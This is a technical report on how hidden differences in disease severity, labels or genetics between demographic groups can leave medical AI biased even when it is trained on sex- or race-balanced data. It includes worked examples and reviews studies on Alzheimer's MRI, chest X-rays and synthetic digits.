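# Hidden differences in disease severity and genetics as a source of bias in medical AI trained on balanced data

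## What balanced data, confounding and biased predictions mean

A medical AI model uses a patient's scan, blood tests or records to estimate whether they have a disease. Such models often work better for some demographic groups than for others, and a common remedy is to train them on equal numbers of patients from each group. This sometimes fails, and one possible reason is that the groups differ in something the dataset does not record, such as how far the disease has advanced or which gene variants the patients carry.

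In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) took brain scans from a large public collection, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, and dropped people at random until the sexes matched in number, age and diagnosis. That left 153 healthy and 63 ill people of each sex. They then trained the same type of model fifty times, on ten random divisions of the data. On average, the models detected the disease in 83.8% of the women who had it but only 71.1% of the men. The models also wrongly flagged 13.0% of healthy men as ill, compared with 8.6% of healthy women.

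Differences in severity do not seem to explain why the women were easier to diagnose. The team compared three clinical scores of severity, and two showed no significant difference between the sexes. On the third, the differences that appeared pointed to worse disease in men, which should have made men easier to diagnose. Two factors outside the dataset could still play a part, though the team tested neither. Healthy older men may have more Alzheimer's-type damage without symptoms, which would make healthy and ill men look more alike on a scan, and vascular disease may contribute more often to men's dementia.

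The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each test set held only about nine ill women and nine ill men, and the significance tests assume the fifty runs are independent although they reuse the same people. Studies in this field often find sex effects. *Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease*, a systematic review from January 2026, lists 29 machine-learning studies, of which only three found none. Some of those studies only used sex as a predictor, so these figures do not show how many models were biased.

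### Why balancing became the standard remedy

A diagnostic model learns from examples that each pair an image or record with a label, usually "ill" or "healthy". The model computes a score for every example, and a training procedure adjusts its internal settings in small steps so that the scores move closer to the labels on average. The procedure doesn't specify which features matter, so the model can use any feature that predicts the label. Some of these features are shortcuts, which go with the label in the dataset without being signs of the disease, such as a treatment device visible on an X-ray. Developers then choose a threshold, and the model flags every patient whose score reaches it.

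Training reduces the *average* error, so if most examples come from men, mistakes on women barely affect the average. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) explains that training then favours whatever works for the majority.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect on chest X-rays in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained models on men only, on women only and on mixtures, keeping the number of cases of each disease equal between the sexes. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than when each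 sex supplied half. Models trained on equal halves did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone, so balance seemed to disadvantage neither. The team urged regulators to recommend it explicitly.

Later work also suggests that balanced training data can help. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation* (December 2025) found that models outlining the prostate on MRI scans did best for both Black and White patients when each group supplied half the training data. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), a standard model performed better for men when men dominated the training set, and equally well for both sexes when the data was balanced. Other results were mixed. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (2024), sex-balanced training cut the share of women's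 coronary disease that the models missed from 24.9% to 4.8%, but lowered overall accuracy on a heart failure dataset from 84% to 76%. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (July 2026) found that balanced sampling on its own closed only part of a sex gap in pneumonia detection.

### Group-balanced and jointly balanced data

"Balanced" can mean two things. Group-balanced data contain equal numbers of people from each demographic group. In jointly balanced data, the disease label is also equally common in every group, as in the Alzheimer's study.

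In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) trained four types of model on a widely used dataset of Indian liver patients, 441 men and 142 women. They first brought each sex up to 595 records with software that creates synthetic patients by interpolating between real ones, so 453 of the women's records were artificial. The data were then group-balanced, but 54% of the men's records (324) were labelled as diseased, compared with 31% of the women's (187). Three of the model types missed more disease in women, by 13, 20 and 29 percentage points, while the fourth missed 5 points more in men. All four raised more false alarms in men. Sex was one of the inputs, so a model could produce much of this pattern just by learning that men's records are more often labelled as diseased. This would not require a hidden factor, so the liver study is weaker evidence for one than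 the Alzheimer's study.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, point out that balancing groups alone does not make label and group independent. Joint balancing does, by giving each record with label *y* from group *a* the weight

*w*(*y*, *a*) = P(*y*) P(*a*) / P(*y*, *a*).

The numerator is how common the combination would be if label and group were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. With Straw and Wu's counts, an ill woman's record gets a weight of 1.37 and an ill man's gets 0.79. After weighting, each sex has the equivalent of 255.5 ill patients out of 595. Developers can reach the same balance by discarding records from the larger combinations or repeating records from the smaller ones.

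### Measuring a performance gap

The counts below are invented for illustration. Each group has 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, so the data are jointly balanced. The model gives each patient one of three scores as the predicted probability of disease and flags anyone who scores 50% or more.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored 80% (of whom ill) | 200 (160) | 160 (128) |
| Patients scored 20% (of whom ill) | 0 (0) | 200 (40) |
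| Patients scored 5% (of whom ill) | 800 (40) | 640 (32) |
| True positive rate | 160/200 = 80% | 128/200 = 64% |
| False positive rate | 40/800 = 5% | 32/800 = 4% |

The true positive rate is the share of people with the disease that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease that it flags. A performance gap is a difference between groups in a measure like these. Here, the gap is 16 points in the true positive rate.

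A model is calibrated if 20% of the patients it scores at 20% are ill, and likewise for every other score. This model is calibrated in both groups, but it misses 72 ill patients in Group 2 and 40 in Group 1. The gap comes from the 200 people in Group 2 with ambiguous images, who might, for example, have mild disease or a condition that resembles it. A group's case mix is the combination of mild, severe and otherwise different cases within it.

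Lowering the threshold for Group 2 to a score of 20% would let the model catch 168 of the 200 ill patients, but false alarms would rise from 32 to 192.

Some gaps between groups come mainly from the threshold, and others from how well the model ranks patients. In the Alzheimer's study, the model ranked men less accurately than women, with an AUC of 0.862 against 0.950, and no choice of threshold would have made performance equal. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and found that no model's AUC differed significantly by race within either of two hospitals. However, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

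The same team also pretrained image models on race-balanced data, and the median gap in false positive rate was 0.096, compared with 0.089 without balancing. This is a limited test of balancing, because the final classifiers were still trained on a random sample of the pooled training images, without balancing by race. The AUC results also don't establish that the models' rankings are equally accurate for every race, because at the first hospital a typical AUC difference had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant, and the median observed difference was 0.06.

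### A diagram with four variables

Causal diagrams help to state where a gap might come from. Letters stand for variables and arrows for direct causes. Four variables are enough: *A* is the demographic group, *Y* the disease label, *X* the image or record that the model receives, and *U* a hidden factor. Disease changes how a scan looks, so an arrow runs from *Y* to *X*. If *U* is, say, the stage of the disease, it changes the scan too:

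*A* ↔ *U* → *X* ← *Y*

The double-headed arrow means that *U* is distributed differently in different groups, without implying that group membership causes the difference. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use this convention in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They call the situation in the diagram "presentation shift", in which the disease is equally common in two groups but looks different in the data. In symbols, P(*Y* | *A*) = P(*Y*), while P(*X* | *Y*, *A*) ≠ P(*X* | *Y*). Joint balancing makes the equality hold but does not remove the inequality.

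Hidden factors can enter elsewhere as well. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, separate the true disease from the recorded label and give a medical example for each route:

- Referral policies for ultrasound vary by place, so patients in different places reach the scanner at different stages, and *U* affects *X*.
- Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group, and *U* affects the disease itself.
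- Software extracts labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, so *U* affects only the label.

### Confounders and mediators

Epidemiologists usually mean something narrower by "confounder". *Confounding caused by causal-effect covariability* (2018) gives the term a standard definition, as a variable with a causal effect on both the exposure and the outcome. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, who also die soonest. Severity then affects both treatment and death, so the drug looks worse than it is.

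Older definitions required only that a confounder precede the exposure and be associated with both the exposure and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, reject this because adjusting for some variables that meet these criteria creates bias where there was none. They propose that a confounder is a pre-exposure variable belonging to some minimal set of variables that removes the confounding when adjusted for. A set is minimal if adjusting for any smaller part of it would not remove the confounding.

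Disease stage does not meet the strict definition of a confounder when the "exposure" is a person's sex, because the stage of a disease does not affect a person's sex. Writers on medical AI, including Pfohl and colleagues, still call such factors confounders. This report uses "hidden confounder" in that broader sense, to mean an unrecorded factor that differs between groups and affects the disease, its label or its appearance in the data.

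The broad sense of confounding includes some mediators, which the strict sense excludes. A mediator is a factor through which group membership or unequal treatment produces an outcome. If poor access to care delays diagnosis, so that disease is more advanced at the time of the scan, then late diagnosis is a mediator. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, note that advanced disease can be easier to see, so a model may score well on a group because that group reaches hospital late, and the good score can hide a weakness in the model. Researchers disagree about whether a comparison between groups should adjust for severity that unequal care has produced.

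### Three meanings of "bias"

*Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) defines bias as anything that causes an algorithm to produce "differential or inequitable outputs and outcomes". That covers unequal performance, predictions that are systematically wrong for one group, and harm to patients. These often occur together but can occur separately.

A model can perform unequally across groups without making systematically wrong predictions, as in the illustrative table. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model, calibrated for every group, will not generally have equal true and false positive rates across groups whose data differ. The task may be harder in one group. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast tissue, which can obscure the lungs on a chest X-ray. They note that in Larrazabal's experiments the model still detected collapsed lung less well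 in women than in men even when it had trained only on women. However, Ferrante and Echeveste cite a later experiment on the same kind of data that pointed to peculiarities of the datasets rather than anatomy.

Faulty labels can also make predictions systematically wrong for a group even when every measured gap looks small. The best-known case is a commercial risk model that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs understated how ill they were, and so did the model's predictions. Testing the model against costs would not expose the error, because the test labels contain it too. According to an October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, replacing the cost measure substantially raised the share of Black patients identified for extra care.

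How much incorrect labels harm a model depends partly on whether it can distinguish between the groups. Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them against the correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the images revealed group membership only weakly, but it tended to fall more for the mislabelled group when the images revealed membership clearly.

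An accurate model can cause harm, depending on what doctors do with its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that limits palliative radiotherapy to the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These patients now die earlier than they would have with treatment, the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours widens, and the model's AUC goes up.

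Equal performance does not protect patients either. Ferrante and Echeveste describe how any gap in accuracy can be closed trivially by replacing more and more of the model's predictions with coin tosses, until it is equally useless for both groups.

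## What balancing changes in theory, and what it leaves alone

Balancing changes how many records of each kind a dataset contains, but not what those records look like. Whether developers randomly discard ill women's records, repeat them or reweight them, the share of ill women with advanced disease stays the same, apart from chance variation. If that share is different among ill men, the difference remains after balancing.

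### Why the weights cancel

All records with the same group *a* and the same label *y* form a cell, such as "women, ill". Let P be the distribution of the original data and Q the distribution after balancing. Balancing multiplies the probability of each record by a weight that is the same throughout the cell:

Q(*x*, *u*, *a*, *y*) = *w*(*y*, *a*) P(*x*, *u*, *a*, *y*),

where *x* is the image and *u* the hidden factor. The probability of the whole cell changes by the same weight, so Q(*a*, *y*) = *w*(*y*, *a*) P(*a*, *y*). Dividing the first equation by the second gives the distribution inside the cell, and the weight cancels:

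Q(*x*, *u* | *a*, *y*) = P(*x*, *u* | *a*, *y*).

This holds for any weight that depends only on group and label, so it applies to both group-balanced and jointly balanced data. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses the same property to calculate the effect of resampling, holding the proportions inside each resampled group constant. Schrouff and colleagues prove the related result that if the signs of disease differ between groups among patients with the same label, they will in general still differ after joint balancing.

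Suppose a dataset has 800 ill patients from Group 1, including 640 with severe disease, and 200 ill patients from Group 2, including 80 with severe disease.

| | Group 1: severe / mild | Group 2: severe / mild | Mild share of all ill patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 640 / 160 | 80 / 120 | 28% |
| Group 1 cut to 200 at random | 160 / 40 | 80 / 120 | 40% |
| Group 2 repeated four times | 640 / 160 | 320 / 480 | 40% |

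In every row, 80% of Group 1's cases are severe, compared with 40% of Group 2's. Balancing changes the mix of cases the model trains on. Mild cases now make up 40% of the ill patients, so errors on mild disease count for more during training. This is one way balancing can help even when the groups differ in severity. But repeating records adds no new patients, so the model still has only 120 different mild cases from Group 2 to learn from.

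Developers sometimes balance on other recorded variables too. In their Alzheimer's study, Klingenberg and colleagues matched men and women on age as well as diagnosis. The weight then depends on age, and the same cancellation happens among people of the same sex, diagnosis and age. Matching on age can therefore reduce a difference in severity that comes from age, but not one between men and women of the same age. Synthetic patients, like those in Straw and Wu's liver study, do not fit the formula exactly, but they add no information about kinds of patient missing from the dataset.

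Balancing on one variable can also disturb another. In an example adapted from Schrouff and colleagues, a quarter of the patients are ill, all of the ill patients are women, and a third of the healthy ones are. Half of the patients are women. If developers equalise the numbers of ill and healthy patients, two thirds of the dataset will be women. Joint balancing avoids this. Applying the weight from the previous section gives

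Q(*x*, *y*, *a*) = P(*x* | *y*, *a*) P(*y*) P(*a*).

The formula doesn't change how the disease appears in each group, P(*x* | *y*, *a*). It also keeps each group's share of the dataset, P(*a*), so data that are 90% male stay 90% male. To make the groups equal in size as well, developers replace P(*a*) with one divided by the number of groups.

### A performance gap that comes from severity

In the next illustration, half of each group is ill, so joint balancing has nothing left to correct. Severe disease accounts for 80% of the ill patients in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2. A model detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. Its true positive rates are:

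- Group 1: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%
- Group 2: 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 60% = 74%

The model detects equally severe disease equally well in both groups, but it misses 26% of the ill patients in Group 2 and 12% in Group 1 because severity differs between the groups. Such a difference can arise when doctors diagnose one group later, an example that *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives for chest X-rays.

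The 14-point gap equals the 40-point difference between the groups in the share of severe cases multiplied by the 35-point difference between the model's detection rates for severe and mild cases. Balancing does not change the first difference, but retraining on balanced data may reduce the second. If the new model detected 75% of mild cases and as many severe cases as before, the true positive rates would be 91% and 83%, and the gap would be 8 points. A gap that narrows after balancing can therefore still come from a hidden difference in severity.

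If the dataset recorded severity, developers could weight the ill patients so that 60% of them in each group had severe disease. The original model's true positive rate would then be 81% in both groups, which would show that the case mix explains the gap. But this would not help patients, because most of Group 2's cases in the clinic would still be mild, and the model would still miss 26% of the group's ill patients.

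### Wrong predictions that balancing moves between groups

In the severity illustration, the model's predictions could be correct on average for each group. A hidden factor can also make predictions systematically wrong.

Suppose patients with a certain test reading have a 30% risk of disease in Group 1 and a 50% risk in Group 2, perhaps because of an unrecorded gene variant. Overall, the disease and the reading are each equally common in the two groups. The model receives the reading but not the group, so its best prediction is the average risk among everyone with that reading.

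| | 90% of patients from Group 1 | Half from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 32% | 40% |
| Error for Group 1 (true risk 30%) | 2 points too high | 10 points too high |
| Error for Group 2 (true risk 50%) | 18 points too low | 10 points too low |

Balancing raises the prediction from 32% to 40%. This reduces the error for Group 2 and increases it for Group 1, but the two errors always add up to 20 points, the difference between the true risks. Balancing helps if the aim is to reduce the largest error, which falls from 18 points to 10. But if 90% of the patients in the clinic come from Group 1, the average error rises from 3.6 points to 10.

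The general formula, which Jones and Glocker also use, is

P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = Σ P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *a*) P(*a* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the groups. The prediction is an average of the groups' true risks, weighted by how likely a patient with image *x* is to belong to each group. If the image reveals the group almost perfectly, nearly all the weight falls on the correct group. An ideal model then predicts each group's own risk, with or without balancing.

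Medical images vary a lot in how much information they contain about a patient's group. Jones and Glocker trained models to identify patients' groups from several kinds of image and obtained AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986. Age was consistently easy to predict, while sex was especially hard to predict from photographs of the retina. The errors in the table are therefore more likely with images that contain little information about the group.

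### When joint balancing succeeds

Schrouff and colleagues give sufficient conditions for joint balancing to work. They divide the image into parts according to what causes what. Let *D* be the part that has a causal connection to the disease but not to the group, such as the outline of a tumour. Let *R* be the rest, which includes features connected only to the group and features connected to both. The conditions are:

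- *D* is independent of *A* given *Y* in the balanced data. Among ill patients, the signs in *D* look the same in every group, and likewise among healthy patients.
- E<sub>Q</sub>[*Y* | *X*] = E<sub>Q</sub>[*Y* | *D*]. In the balanced data, the rest of the image adds nothing to the prediction once the model has *D*.

If both hold, the best predictor on the balanced data will have the same average error on any dataset where the link between group and disease is stronger, weaker or reversed. No other predictor will do better on those datasets. The guarantee covers only changes in that link, so the overall frequency of the disease and how it looks in each group must stay the same.

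Since *R* adds nothing, the prediction depends only on *D*. Since *D* has the same distribution in every group once the label is fixed, changing each group's share of ill or healthy patients does not change the relationship between *D* and *Y*. The average error therefore stays the same, and the true and false positive rates are equal across groups.

Because the weights cancel, balancing leaves the distribution of *D* inside each cell unchanged, so the first condition holds after balancing only if it held before. The first condition fails in the severity illustration because the ill patients in Group 1 show more signs of severe disease. If group membership itself causes the difference in severity, those signs belong to *R* rather than *D*. They still help to predict the disease, so the second condition fails instead.

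Joint balancing works when the link between group and disease comes only from how the dataset was assembled. Suppose a hospital contributed mostly ill men and mostly healthy women, and the disease looks the same in both sexes. A model trained on the original data could use body shape to help predict the disease. After joint balancing, body shape no longer predicts the disease, so using it would not improve the model's predictions. In experiments with altered images of digits, Schrouff and colleagues confirmed that balancing can work in this way, and also produced several cases where it failed.

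Balancing can also fail because of another hidden factor, such as which hospital a patient attended. Suppose ill patients of both sexes come mostly from a hospital whose scanner leaves a recognisable mark on its images. Balancing sex and diagnosis doesn't change how often the mark appears among ill women or healthy men, so a model can still use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. If one group's patients go to that hospital more often, the shortcut can also produce a performance gap between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues warn of a similar problem in testing, where an apparent difference between groups in data pooled from several hospitals can be a difference between the hospitals.

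Balancing can also fail without any hidden factor, when one feature depends on both group and disease. This medical example adapts a simple case from Schrouff and colleagues. Half of each group is ill. A spot appears on the scan of every patient who is ill or in Group 1, and on no other scan. Three quarters of the patients have the spot, and two thirds of those are ill. The best model using only the scan therefore predicts a 67% risk when the spot is present and 0% when it is absent. Its average prediction is 67% for Group 1 and 33% for Group 2, although the true figure is 50% for both.

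Balancing can even introduce a difference between groups. This can happen when the recorded features are causes of the disease, as in models that predict a future heart attack from risk factors. In the following illustration, the two groups are equal in size and half of each has a certain risk factor:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disease without the factor | 20% | 60% |
| Risk of disease with the factor | 40% | 80% |
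| Share with the factor, original data | 50% | 50% |
| Share with the factor, after joint balancing | 55% | 45% |

Balancing makes the disease equally common in both groups by giving more weight to ill patients in Group 1, who have the factor more often than healthy ones, and to healthy patients in Group 2, who have it less often than ill ones. Schrouff and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of 10,000 records. After balancing, group and label were unrelated, but a feature that had been independent of the group now depended on it (*p* < 0.0001).

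All of these results concern the best possible predictor. Balancing does not stop a real model from learning internal features that mix signs of disease with signs of group membership, so the model can fail even when the data meet both conditions.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues classify differences between groups by which part of the data changes. They distinguish cases where the recorded features cause the outcome from cases where the disease causes the features, as is usual in imaging.

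| Type of shift | What differs between groups | What is the same | What joint balancing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each feature is, P(*X* \| *A*) | Risk at given features, P(*Y* \| *X*, *A*) | Can make the risk at given features differ |
| Outcome shift | Risk at given features, P(*Y* \| *X*, *A*) | How common each feature is, P(*X* \| *A*) | Does not generally remove the difference, and can make the features differ |
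| Label shift | How common the disease is, P(*Y* \| *A*) | How the disease looks, P(*X* \| *Y*, *A*) | Removes the difference |
| Presentation shift | How the disease looks, P(*X* \| *Y*, *A*) | How common the disease is, P(*Y* \| *A*) | Nothing |

Covariate shift occurs when, for example, one group is older but people of the same age have the same risk in both groups. In this case, joint balancing can do harm by creating a difference between the groups that does not exist among real patients. Suppose that 10% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2 have a disease, and that two patients, one from each group, have identical records and a true risk of 20%. After developers balance the data so that half of each group is ill, records like these correspond to a risk of 69% in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2.

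In outcome shift, the recorded risk factors are distributed the same way across groups, but an unrecorded factor, such as a gene variant that is more common in one group, raises that group's risk.

Joint balancing suits label shift, but balanced data misstate how common the disease is. Suppose the prevalences are again 10% in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2, and a certain reading is three times as common among ill people as among healthy ones in both groups. The true risk at that reading is 25% in Group 1 and 43% in Group 2, but a model trained on data in which half of each group is ill will predict 75% for both. Developers can correct the scores if they know each patient's group and the real prevalence in each group. Without a correction, according to Pfohl and colleagues, even an ideal model that receives the group as an input is not guaranteed to be calibrated in the full population if the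 selection of its training data depended on both group and label.

In presentation shift, every joint balancing weight is 1 because the disease is already equally common in both groups. Developers can still equalise the size of the groups, but that does not change how the disease looks in each group. The severity illustration is an example of presentation shift.

Real data often combine several shifts. For example, groups may differ both in how common the disease is and in how it looks, in which case joint balancing corrects only the difference in prevalence.

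Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, reach similar conclusions about remedies. They consider resampling theoretically sound when differences in prevalence are artefacts of data collection. For unfair differences in presentation, they say it is unclear whether any general remedy exists apart from collecting better data. They also discuss a source of bias missing from the table, which arises when doctors or software label the groups by different rules. If some ill patients in one group are labelled "healthy", whether a patient is truly ill is the hidden factor, and balancing leaves the share of wrong labels in each cell unchanged.

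*No Fair Lunch* points out that a real biological difference and an artefact of unequal care can leave the same pattern in the data, so choosing a remedy requires knowledge from outside the dataset. Breast cancer can look different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and a model should use that difference. But a difference caused by local referral policies may disappear when the model moves to another hospital.

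### Why even the best model can perform unequally

The best possible model predicts the true probability of disease given all its inputs. Pfohl and colleagues show that its performance can still differ between groups under each of the four shifts and their combinations.

For a model that is calibrated in every group, the reason is visible in the formula for the true positive rate. Let P(*r* | *a*) be the share of group *a* with risk score *r*, and let *t* be the threshold. A fraction *r* of the patients with score *r* are ill, so

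true positive rate = (sum of *r* P(*r* | *a*) over scores of at least *t*) / (sum of *r* P(*r* | *a*) over all scores).

The rate depends only on the threshold and how the risk scores are distributed in the group. This is why the calibrated model in the previous section's illustrative table missed more disease in Group 2, where more people had intermediate scores.

When the model is the best possible one for each group, the performance gap between groups comes entirely from differences in their distributions of risk scores. A poor model can have the same kind of gap for another reason, such as training on too few patients from one group. A gap alone therefore doesn't show whether better training would help.

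Label shift is a partial exception. Since the disease looks the same in both groups, any model that receives only the image will have the same true positive rate in both groups, and the same false positive rate, however accurate it is. This is no longer guaranteed if the model also receives the patient's group. In the illustration of label shift, a model that receives the group gives the same reading a score of 25% in Group 1 and 43% in Group 2. With a threshold of 40%, it flags patients with that reading only if they are in Group 2. Its predictions are more accurate than those of a model without the group, but its true positive rate can differ between groups.

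### Removing group information from the model

Some developers try to stop a diagnostic model from using group membership. In a common method, they train a second network to predict the patient's group from the diagnostic model's internal features, and penalise the diagnostic model when those predictions are correct. The aim is to give the features the same distribution in every group.

Jones and colleagues prove a limit on removing group information from a model's features. They call the removal effective if ordinary training would have kept that information, and harmless if the remaining features still contain everything in the image that helps to predict the label. An ideal ordinary model keeps group information only if it helps to predict the label in the training data, but removing it is harmless only if it doesn't help in the test data. The removal therefore cannot be both effective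 and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps only useful information, which may not hold for a real model with limited data. The team therefore compared ordinary training with two methods for removing group information, using 660 training runs of a fairly small image network on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. When both the training and test data were unaltered, the main method they tested never clearly improved accuracy for either group and sometimes reduced it considerably.

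The researchers then biased the training data for one group by altering the images, removing some of the patients or changing some of the labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the bias affected the images and the images clearly revealed the group. When group membership was hard to detect, the method substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, probably because the few features that revealed the group were also signs of the disease.

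This benefit is real but narrow, and it depends on the bias being absent when the model is used. A hospital that trains a model on patients similar to those it will be used on would not meet that requirement.

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, explain that when the groups differ in unrecorded severity, the approach treats patients with different disease the same and may treat patients with similar disease differently because of their group. In the severity illustration, 80 of the 100 ill patients in Group 1 have severe disease, compared with 40 of the 100 in Group 2. For the features to have the same distribution among the ill patients of both groups, at least 40 severe patients from Group 1 must share their features with mild patients from Group 2, so the model has to give them the same risk score.

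Balancing the prevalence first does not solve this, because disease severity still differs between the ill patients of the two groups. If the prevalence differs and developers do not balance it, removing all group information also means that the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. For a disease that affects 10% of one group and 30% of the other, they would add up to at least 20 percentage points.

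Petersen and colleagues still list simple balanced training among the most promising practical ways to improve performance in a disadvantaged group, along with collecting more data from that group and checking for biased labels. They also point out that a model whose features reveal a patient's group does not necessarily use that information to make a diagnosis.

### Giving the model the group label

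The opposite approach is to give the model each patient's group as an input. This corrects the predictions in the illustration with a single test reading, because the model can then predict 30% for Group 1 and 50% for Group 2. More generally, Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model with access to the group is calibrated for every group under all the shifts in the table, if the training data represent the patients it will serve.

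In the simulations, which used 50,000 training records per setting, adding the group as a feature generally made the predicted risks more accurate. The exceptions were covariate shift, where the group adds no information beyond the other features, and data in which the other features already revealed the group. The true and false positive rates did not always both improve. Often the model detected more of the people with the outcome but also raised more false alarms, or it did less of both.

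The group label cannot add information that is missing from the image. In the scan illustration, a model given the group label can diagnose everyone in Group 2 correctly, because only ill patients in that group have the spot. Everyone in Group 1 has the spot, so the model can only predict 50% for all of them. Its predictions are now calibrated in both groups, but they don't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones in Group 1. Similarly, the label can help a model interpret a faint sign, because Group 2 has more mild disease, but it doesn't make the sign clearer.

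Pfohl and colleagues also predicted income from US census data, where one combined race and ethnicity category made up less than 1% of the records. The model was poorly calibrated for that category. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. They suggest the single model may have fitted the category badly because it was so small.

Telling a model which group a patient belongs to can preserve a bias. *No Fair Lunch* suggests asking whether a difference between groups would still exist in an unbiased setting. Older people would still have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, so a model should take age into account, and developers may need to supply it if the scan does not reveal it. But if a skin cancer dataset includes only people who could get an appointment with a dermatologist, unequal access may make the disease look more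 common in one racial group than it is. A model that receives race as an input can repeat that error in its predictions.

Finally, the group is often a crude substitute for the hidden factor. Suppose the 50% risk in Group 2 is an average across two equal halves: patients with a certain gene variant, who have a 90% risk, and patients without it, who have a 10% risk. A model that has the group label but not the variant will predict 50% for all of them. This prediction matches the group's average risk but is off by 40 percentage points for every patient.

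## Experiments that balanced the training groups

If a model performs worse for women only because it trained on too few of them, the gap should close as developers add women to the training data, and reverse once women are the majority. Several teams have tested this by varying the mix of groups in the training data and measuring performance for each group on patients left out of training. Some gaps changed as expected, but others remained at every mix. In one case, researchers traced much of the gap to chest drains, which the original labels did not identify.

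### When balancing works

Larrazabal and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2020. They used two public collections of chest X-rays, the NIH dataset (112,120 images from a US government hospital) and CheXpert (224,316 images from Stanford Hospital). They varied women's share of the training data in steps of 25 percentage points, repeated the experiment on 20 random divisions of the data, and checked the results with three network designs. In both collections, models trained on one sex did worse on the other.

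The best argument for balancing was that a model trained on equal numbers of men's and women's images performed about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone, despite having half as many images of that sex. Either the model also learned something useful about women from the men's images, as the team believed, or half as many women's images were enough.

Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on images in which they controlled every feature. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, and covered the top of each image with red or blue noise. The colour stood in for the demographic group. In the unbalanced training data, the colour usually matched the correct answer, so a network could use it as a shortcut. In the test images, the colour was unrelated to the answer.

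| Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the answer | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Jointly balanced, with a further hidden factor | 76.9% | 55.5% |
| Jointly balanced, with colour depending on both group and answer | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing the training groups more than doubled accuracy in the worst-performing group and changed what the network learned. Before balancing, the researchers could recover the colour from the network's internal features 99.6% of the time, but afterwards they did no better than guessing.

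The additional hidden factor was a green cross in the top left or top right corner, and its position also correlated with the answer during training. The researchers balanced colour against answer but ignored the cross, as a developer who didn't know about it would. Accuracy in the worst group was then 55.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In the last row of the table, one colour appeared only on training images with one of the two answers. This resembles the scan example in the previous section, where a spot appeared on every patient who was ill or in Group 1. A network that relies on the colour will be wrong about every test image that pairs it with the other answer, which explains the score of zero.

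Balancing can also reduce accuracy. In a text version of the experiment, networks predicted whether readers had found a product review helpful, and the researchers marked the group by adding artificial endings to common words. Accuracy in the worst group was 40% with joint balancing, up from 9% when only the answers were balanced. But on data similar to each network's own training data, accuracy was 57% with joint balancing and 66% without it.

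These artificial tests show that an unknown factor can undo the benefit of balancing, though not how often this happens in medicine.

### The sex gap in chest X-rays

Larrazabal's averages covered many diseases, and not every gap between men and women depended on the sex ratio of the training data. Models trained only on data from women still detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, less well in women than in men, and some researchers suspected that breast tissue was the cause.

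Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, 2023) tested this explanation on the same two collections. Some patients had up to 184 X-rays, so the team used one per patient to stop a few people from dominating the results. They trained models on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women, repeated this on ten random splits of the data, and tested on equal numbers of men and women. They let the frequency of each disease differ between the sexes, so the 50% mix was group-balanced but not jointly balanced.

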